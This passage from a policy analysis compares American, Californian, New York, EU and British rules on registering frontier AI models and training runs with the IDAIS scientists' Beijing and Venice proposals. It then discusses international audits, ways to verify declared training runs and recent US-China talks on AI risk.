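No American, British or EU authority is known to have replied publicly to any of the IDAIS statements. The policy experts who heard the Venice text in September 2024 included former heads of state, who could no longer commit a government, and *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* records no answer from the experts. The same announcement quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, as saying that many governments had used the statements as a reference for their policies, though Zhang named only China. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in its 2025 governance report.

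Without a reply from the governments, the only way to judge their response is to compare their laws with the scientists' request for registration. A close match doesn't show that the scientists persuaded anyone, and the closest American match predates the statements.

### Biden's reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, a day before the Oxford statement came out, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above its lower threshold for biological models. Their developers had to report three things to the federal government:

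- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of safety tests

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful.

The order had a compute threshold and applied to training runs. The Oxford clause lacked both features, and the Beijing clause added them over four months later. The Beijing signatories may have taken them from the order, though their statement does not mention it.

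The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, tested the reporting duty in a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule on 9 September 2024. By coincidence, TC260 published its own threshold proposal in China the same day. Under the proposed American rule, a company would notify the Bureau every quarter if it was running a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned to start one within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

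The rule would in effect have required registration. Developers would have had to report a training run, usually before it started, but would not have needed permission to proceed. The Bureau would have gained the information about training runs that the Beijing signatories wanted, but no power to stop a run.

The Bureau justified the rule mainly on military grounds. It said the government needed to know whether American industry could supply safe and reliable models for defence, and whether hostile states might steal or misuse them. Critics in Congress and industry replied that lawmakers had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in emergencies and had never meant it as a basis for regulating commercial software.

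The Bureau never finished the rule. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, which in the Republican platform's words "hinders AI Innovation". He revoked it on his first day back in office, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. This ended the federal duty to report training runs before anyone could see how well it worked.

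### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

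1. Officials develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials.

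An earlier draft of the order included a request for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing a largely voluntary federal approach, while shifting the emphasis from AI safety under Biden's order to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

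The White House finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies at the White House meeting on 4 August accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry could not find out which models it covered. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

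The framework's contents are known only from people briefed on them, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible instead of early ones.

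This arrangement has several weaknesses as a substitute for a register. A developer that does not come forward breaks no rule. Because the test is classified, a company outside the discussions can't work out whether its model is covered, whereas under Biden's order it could have calculated its compute. Officials also learn about a model when it is nearly finished, months later than they would from a notice of a planned training run. Advance notice would matter most for the excluded open models.

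Yet the administration has blocked access to models, which a simple register could not do. Ten days after Trump signed the order, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the controls as a ban on foreign users, but in practice the American public lost access too, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns about the release.

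Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model more widely in July, after what Axios called a "green light" from the administration. Sources told CNBC that officials were by then deciding which companies could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of CNBC's report). A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

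Critics from different political camps have called the result licensing, although the order disclaims this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress makes the same argument and adds that Biden's reporting rules, which Trump had called a burden on innovation, were small by comparison. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials can secretly favour one company over another. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that a government that can block a company's revenue could demand control over what models are allowed to output.

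The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system unless an existing or new statute authorized it. Export controls rest on a statute, which may be why the administration used them, but they are designed to control what reaches foreigners and do not require anyone to tell the government about a model.

The NYU center is more hopeful and thinks the classified test could become the basis for a compulsory system, because it gives the government a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The Oxford signatories asked for a capability threshold without saying how to measure one, and a test like this would provide a way, at least for cyberattacks.

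In late September, Trump and six companies signed another voluntary accord, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By December the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could learn a good deal about training runs, but they would work for the companies. The government receives incident reports, but only after something has gone wrong.

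### Bills in Congress

Proposals in Congress have moved from reporting requirements towards federal testing. A bill introduced in the House on 25 June 2026 would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

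By early December, three more ambitious proposals were under consideration. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have frontier models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse a licence, which every advanced model would need before release |
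| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block release, and limit how fast capabilities or the inputs to development grow |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the Beijing signatories' interest in training. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. A limit on inputs could also cover compute, and officials could enforce a compute limit only if they knew about training runs. However, most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, and it has only one Republican sponsor.

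None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In June, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the change a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change matters for registration because state laws are the only American laws now in place that make frontier developers file anything regularly.

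### California

California's legislature passed the first of these, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to send the state's attorney general the protocol and an annual statement of compliance. These filings would have come close to a register of covered models, but the bill's safety requirements went well beyond registration.

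Three of the most prominent IDAIS signatories, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, supported the bill in a joint letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill a year before Hendrycks signed the Shanghai statement. The bill imposed much heavier duties than registration, so their support is weak evidence of how they would have designed a register.

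OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta and Google also objected. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued, as critics of compute thresholds often do, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

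Newsom then asked three experts to lead a working group on what to do instead. One was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had signed the Venice statement a few weeks earlier. The group's report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and public bodies check those disclosures. The report shaped SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The act took effect in January 2026.

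SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the developer provides | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks (large developers) | The public | Reviewed every year |
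| A report on a new model and its intended uses, with a summary of risk assessments from large developers | The public | By the day of release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use (large developers) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

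This is not registration of models or training runs, because nobody has to tell the state that a run has started and no official keeps a list of models. An official could compile a list from the public reports, but it would contain only released models. The quarterly summaries go further than registration in one respect, because they deal with models that a company uses internally and has not released. McKernon and colleagues' design for a register did not cover those models.

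The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives officials no power to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while other companies and investors continued to argue that separate state rules would be costly to follow and that Congress should write a single set of rules.

Cuéllar, who has since moved to Anthropic, also helped write *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law. The guide presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while officials know too little to write stricter rules. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had justified the national register similarly in 2023. But according to the guide, California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to settle basic questions such as which companies the law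 should cover.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

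The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, still differs from California's in two ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The statement gives details such as their addresses, owners and contact people, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without one.

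So New York will have a register of companies, not models. A developer that trained three new models in a year would not need three entries, and its statement would not reveal that a fourth was in training. The statement resembles the first row of McKernon and colleagues' form without the rest, though officials should at least learn from it whom to ask. A company meets the condition for operating by filing, and the office does not judge whether its models are safe.

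*Trust but Verify* says Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53. Together, three large states could in time gather much of the information a federal register would hold. But each would have only part of it, and none can classify documents or use intelligence agencies to check them.

### The European Union

Of the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act is the closest to the Beijing clause. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

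The two-week notification period can start as soon as a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. According to a recital, developers can know this before training ends because they plan their compute in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. On that reading, the Commission would learn of both the large and the very large hypothetical models at about the time training began. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the duty concerns models meant for the European market, so a company that trained a model purely for its own research might not have to file anything.

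The notification must include information showing that the model has met the threshold, chiefly the compute figure. Separate duties cover more detailed documents on training, testing and security. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each such model. The act instead uses the word "registration" for a database of AI systems with sensitive uses such as hiring. Many of these systems are built on models far behind the frontier.

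The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. An official list would be much better evidence than outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. Customers could also check whether a model is listed, as in Hadfield's proposals, although the act does not forbid them to use an unlisted model.

Unlike the American framework, the EU's rules for these models cover open-weight ones. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Beijing signatories asked for this kind of power, although the Commission's applies only to the European market.

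Enforcement is very new. The duty to notify began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The incidents that OpenAI is not known to have reported happened in May and June 2026, before the Commission had its full powers, so they don't show how companies will behave now that they could be fined for not reporting.

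European companies objected more to the timetable than to the notification requirement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, saying that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. Meta declined to sign the code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. It must still notify under the act, whether or not it signs the code.

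### Britain

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in vaguer words and did not announce a bill. In late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Ministers then postponed it, reportedly in part to align with the Trump administration, and the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the end of 2025.

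Even the law the British government promised was about testing, and the government never said it would include a register. Britain's AI Security Institute examines some models before release, but only when their developers let it, and it sees only what they choose to show it. It has some of the best technical staff of any government, and may know more about an individual model than the European Commission would learn from a compute figure.

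### The regimes against the Beijing clause

The table covers each element of the Beijing clause separately. "Partly" means that the regime covers only some of the relevant models or companies, or that officials get the information another way. The first row describes a duty that no longer exists. The table omits the bills in Congress because none has passed.

| Regime | Models on record? | Training runs on record? | Threshold | Visibility for government | Power to stop dangerous models |
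|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and proposed rule (revoked January 2025) | Yes | Yes, including planned runs | Compute, 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Trump's 2026 framework | Partly: closed models that developers volunteer | No | Capability, classified | Partly | Partly: none in the framework, but officials have used export controls |
| California, SB 53 | Partly: public reports at release | No | Compute, 10²⁶ FLOP, plus revenue for most duties | Partly: internal risks and incidents | No |
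| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Partly: a register of large developers | No | As in California | Partly | No |
| EU, AI Act | Yes | Partly: notice of runs for models meant for the EU market | Compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU market |
| Britain (voluntary testing) | No | No | None in law | Partly: models that companies submit | No |

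## From national registers to an international agreement

A national register shows a government only what happens in its own country. A developer can train a model abroad, and a model registered in one country can do harm in another. The Beijing and Venice signatories therefore wanted national registers to lead to an arrangement between states, which they outlined in a few sentences.

### The sequence in the two statements

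In Beijing the scientists proposed four steps, according to the text from IDAIS:

1. Each country registers its most advanced models and training runs.
2. Its regulators adopt "globally aligned requirements" that keep AI systems from crossing the red lines.
3. An international audit determines whether the country's rules meet the global standards.
4. The country's access to global markets depends on the result.

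The signatories expected this to prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that breaches the red lines. They also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, but did not say whether one of these institutions would carry out the audit.

Under the Venice plan, also from IDAIS, each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time, it could also set standards for safety cases and enforce them with verification methods, and states that fell short might lose access to markets. States might check each other's declarations of significant training runs only later. The signatories thought that "truly global governance" would require states to go further.

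Neither the Beijing plan nor the Venice plan clearly makes market access depend on having a register, so anyone drafting a treaty from them would have to add that condition. The Beijing audit would assess a country against standards for preventing breaches of the red lines. A country might meet those standards without a register, though its officials would struggle to enforce rules on models they did not know about. In the Venice plan, registration is one of the minimal measures, but the sentence on market access follows one about safety cases.

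Under the signatories' plan, each government would keep its own records, with no central register. The auditor would look at each country's rules, but not necessarily the entries. This makes the plan easier to accept, since China would not have to show American officials what ByteDance was training. But nobody would see the worldwide total. If a company trained a model in one country and ran it from another, each government might assume that the other had registered it. An auditor could also pass a country whose register omitted its largest training run.

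Under the United Nations convention on space objects, adopted in the 1970s, each state keeps a register of what it launches and sends a few facts about each object to the UN, which keeps a public list. The facts include the object's orbit and "general function", so states can enter military satellites under bland descriptions. Governments could do the same for AI, sharing perhaps the date and approximate compute of each training run while keeping test results at home. That would give them a rough shared picture of AI training while revealing few secrets.

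### Certifying countries instead of companies

The Beijing audit closely resembles a proposal that Robert Trager and colleagues published about half a year earlier, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would certify a country if the government supervised civilian AI to an agreed standard. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries, and certification could require a government to apply both bans.

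Trager and colleagues modelled this partly on aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States makes its own assessments, and in January 2014 it downgraded India for weak supervision. Indian airlines could not add flights to American airports until India had recruited more inspectors and regained the top rating in April 2015. This restriction gave the airlines a reason to press their government for improvements.

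| | Beijing statement | Venice statement | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main domestic measures | Registration and aligned requirements | Registration, disclosure and tripwires, then safety cases | Standards, licensing and liability |
| Assessor | An international audit, with no auditor named | An international body that convenes national authorities | An International AI Organization |
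| Penalty | Loss of access to global markets | Penalties such as loss of market access | Import bans, and possibly a ban on chip exports to the country |
| Military AI | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

Trager may have brought the idea to Beijing, but other participants could have known the aviation precedent.

Trager and colleagues are clearer about enforcement, which they assign to importing states. The Beijing signatories did not say who would close the markets or to which products. Read literally, their statement might bar a country that failed the audit from exporting steel. They presumably meant AI products, but even that narrower rule could become very broad. If a shoe factory plans its production with an AI model, its shoes have AI in their supply chain, and the same could be true of most manufactured goods within a few years.

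### A developer from a country that fails

Suppose the global standard requires developers to register large training runs in advance, and one country lets them register afterwards. A company there has trained the very large hypothetical model from the earlier examples, tested it thoroughly and published the results. The auditors fail the country for allowing late registration. When the company offers the model to a group of hospitals abroad, the hospitals' government forbids the purchase. The company's good record makes no difference because the audit assessed its government.

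The company can look for other ways to reach foreign customers.

| What the company tries | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Selling access online from its own servers | Blocked, if the importing country treats online services as imports |
| Exporting a medical scanner that contains the model | Blocked under Trager and colleagues' rule on supply chains; unclear under the Beijing wording |
| Opening a subsidiary in a certified country and running the model there | Unclear, since a certified government would supervise the model's use but did not supervise its training |
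| Training its next model in a certified country | Allowed, and that country's register would record the run |
| Letting a firm in a certified country train a smaller model on its output | Hard to stop, because officials can't easily tell whose output the firm used |
| Publishing the weights | Hard to stop, because there is no sale to block |

If the company earns a billion dollars a year abroad and advance notice costs it a few million, it will probably ask its government to change the law. The audit would have worked as intended. But a company with few foreign customers has little reason to ask, and a government that wants to keep certain training runs secret may refuse.

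Import bans of this kind can also conflict with trade law. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeal judges accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it expected other countries to copy its programme. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that recognised different programmes with comparable results. An AI audit would probably also have to accept different programmes with comparable results, and the Venice signatories wanted states to work towards "mutual recognition" of their safety frameworks.

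### Where the sequence breaks

Losing access to foreign markets would not hurt a developer that never exports, such as a bank that trains a model for its own staff or a company that can profit from domestic sales alone in a country as large as China or the United States. Trager and colleagues' additional penalty, cutting off the supply of chips, would affect such developers. However, the American government already limits chip sales to China for other reasons. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds, though it could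 offer to relax the controls in return for a register. Bessent described Trump's position on the controls as "very firm".

Military models are even harder to bring under an agreement. The Beijing red lines apply to every AI system, so a military one that copied itself without approval would breach them. But armed forces rarely sell their models, and no government is likely to let foreign auditors see what it trains for military use. Leaving military models out, as Trager and colleagues do, makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also gives governments a way to avoid the rules, because the same data centre can switch between training civilian and military models. States could partly remedy this by declaring every training run above a certain size without giving its purpose, much as they do with satellites.

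Open-weight models cross borders without any sale. A certified country could forbid its companies to host or use models from uncertified countries, which would affect large firms more than individuals. An agreement could also treat publishing the weights as an export. China would be reluctant to accept that because its developers rely heavily on open models. The chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai gave prominence to open-source development, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

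The most serious problem at present is that the American government doesn't want a global system. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. If the United States stayed out of an agreement, the members would have to ban American models to enforce it. Many of their own companies depend on those models, so the threat of a ban would not be very credible.

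A government with a large market can require foreign developers to report their models without an audit, though. The EU requires notice of the most powerful models sold there, wherever the developer is based, and an American company can comply regardless of US law. But this does nothing to make other governments keep registers.

Registers may also record different things. The large hypothetical model (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would need notification in the EU but fell below the threshold in Biden's order. In China, its developer would have to file only before offering a service to the public, and New York will record the developer instead of the model. An auditor could confirm that all four jurisdictions had some form of registration without being able to tell how many large models existed. States would need to agree on the minimum contents of an entry, one method of counting compute, and one point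 in the training run at which the duty to register begins. Each state could then require more information for domestic purposes.

To agree on the minimum entry, governments need officials who understand the subject. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written for the talks between the United States and China, argues that distrust is the main obstacle but not the only one. If neither government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up work, their leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". American officials also change with each administration, and the new ones may have to start again.

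### Checking another state's declarations

A state could keep a register that looks complete but omits its most important training run. Other states would therefore want a way to check the register, ideally without seeing the model itself. The Venice signatories mentioned independent audits, software that keeps audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips. They proposed international funds for research on such methods and said the funds should grow to a significant share of global spending on AI research and development.

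Large training runs are easier to check than most software because they need so many chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The very large hypothetical model needs 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so training it takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. A hidden site with 1,000 of the same chips would take more than 28 years. An inspector who knows how many chips a country has can therefore estimate the largest run it could have completed.

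Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might find a secret run on known chips in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments keep track of who owns the specialised chips.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
3. Developers keep a record of each training run.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the declared runs, and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record is genuine.

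The sample can be small. Suppose an operator uses a tenth of its chips for an undeclared run. If inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip involved is about 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1 per cent at 44 chips. If the run uses one chip in a hundred, they need to examine about 460. These figures assume that the inspectors know about the whole site and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. The sample would not include smuggled chips or unrecorded chips from a country's own factories.

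More recent research covers whole agreements between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods of checking compliance. One uses security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A state would have to defeat several methods at once to hide a large violation. But some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested any of it against a determined government.

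Scher and Thiergart of MIRI reached a similar view of the technology in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but pointed out that access for inspectors can often take its place. If chips cannot reliably report what they are computing, inspectors can visit the data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Governments can therefore either wait for better devices or let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres sooner, though inspections bring back the problem of secrecy.

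Changes in how developers train models also complicate the checks. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. An inspector could confirm the total amount of computation but find it hard to tell how much of it was training. Counting operations also doesn't measure what a model can do, so these checks suit a compute threshold much better than a capability threshold.

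Verification may be one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined which kinds of joint research might spread dangerous capabilities or sensitive information, and found research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable for cooperation. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* and found substantial overlap in concerns about transparency and the reliability of AI systems. A register could help with these concerns, but sharing them does not mean that either country wants to exchange records.

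Chinese scholars tend to suggest that China and the United States discuss outside threats they both face. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, names AI-enabled cyberattacks, which either country could mistake for deliberate escalation by the other, and the use of AI by small groups or individuals to misuse biology. A government can discuss both without revealing anything about its own training runs. By contrast, former American officials defended the talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) by arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this might well become more cautious about sharing a register.

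### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

The British government held the first in a series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there that recognised the potential for serious harm from frontier AI. The declaration encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and control the risks, but did not ask governments to register models.

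The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closest to the scientists' concerns. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part but did not sign that text. Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds, including Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier. The companies also said they would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. This disclosure was voluntary, and each company could decide what to disclose and when.

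Later summits moved away from these subjects. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 had many more signatures but no concrete commitments.

The AI safety institutes are the closest existing equivalent of the national authorities in the Venice plan. In November 2024, the United States convened an international network of institutes or equivalent offices from ten governments. Members compare methods and test models jointly. Most cannot compel a company to do anything, so they could not enforce a register even if they agreed on one. China was not a founding member. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes China's counterpart, CnAISDA, as mainly an "engagement platform", so it could represent China in a discussion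 of registers, but it has no register of its own.

The United Nations has wider membership but even less authority over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026), the dialogue first met in Geneva in the summer of 2026, was open to all 193 member states, and was informed by the panel's first report. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can audit a country or demand its records.

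Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and a year later the conference chair's statement backed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. MLex reports that the statement also called on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, help poorer countries build up their AI and develop technical standards. According to Asia Times (2026), 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at the conference.

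An intergovernmental organisation that sets standards could in principle become the body in the Venice plan. But most of the countries joining China have no frontier developers to register, and the United States is unlikely to join while its government objects to global governance of AI, so the organisation would have little to audit outside China.

### The talks between the United States and China

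American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI risks. Bessent said at the time that they would establish a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

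China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In Venice the scientists had asked states to "carve out" AI safety from their wider competition, but the two governments put it on an agenda full of other disputes, including tariffs. This gives the talks the attention of powerful ministries, but a quarrel over tariffs could hold them up.

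During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. Each provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next one by or in November. The American text refers to "super intelligence", a term the White House said both sides had agreed to use, while the Chinese text still refers to AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

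Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. The governments could decide that an unusually large training run warrants notification, but the word "incidents" suggests that something has already gone wrong.

Trump has been less enthusiastic than his officials. At the September meeting he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and within a week he rejected calls to work with China on safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. But on 10 November Bessent said the two countries would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

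This is the most promising item for registration because officials who compare how they test models have to discuss which models to test, and a threshold determines that. They could have this discussion without telling each other which models their companies are training.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for more coordination on the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

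The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese account does not mention this. The agreement would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and does not require either side to tell the other what it is training. According to AsiaOne, the presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

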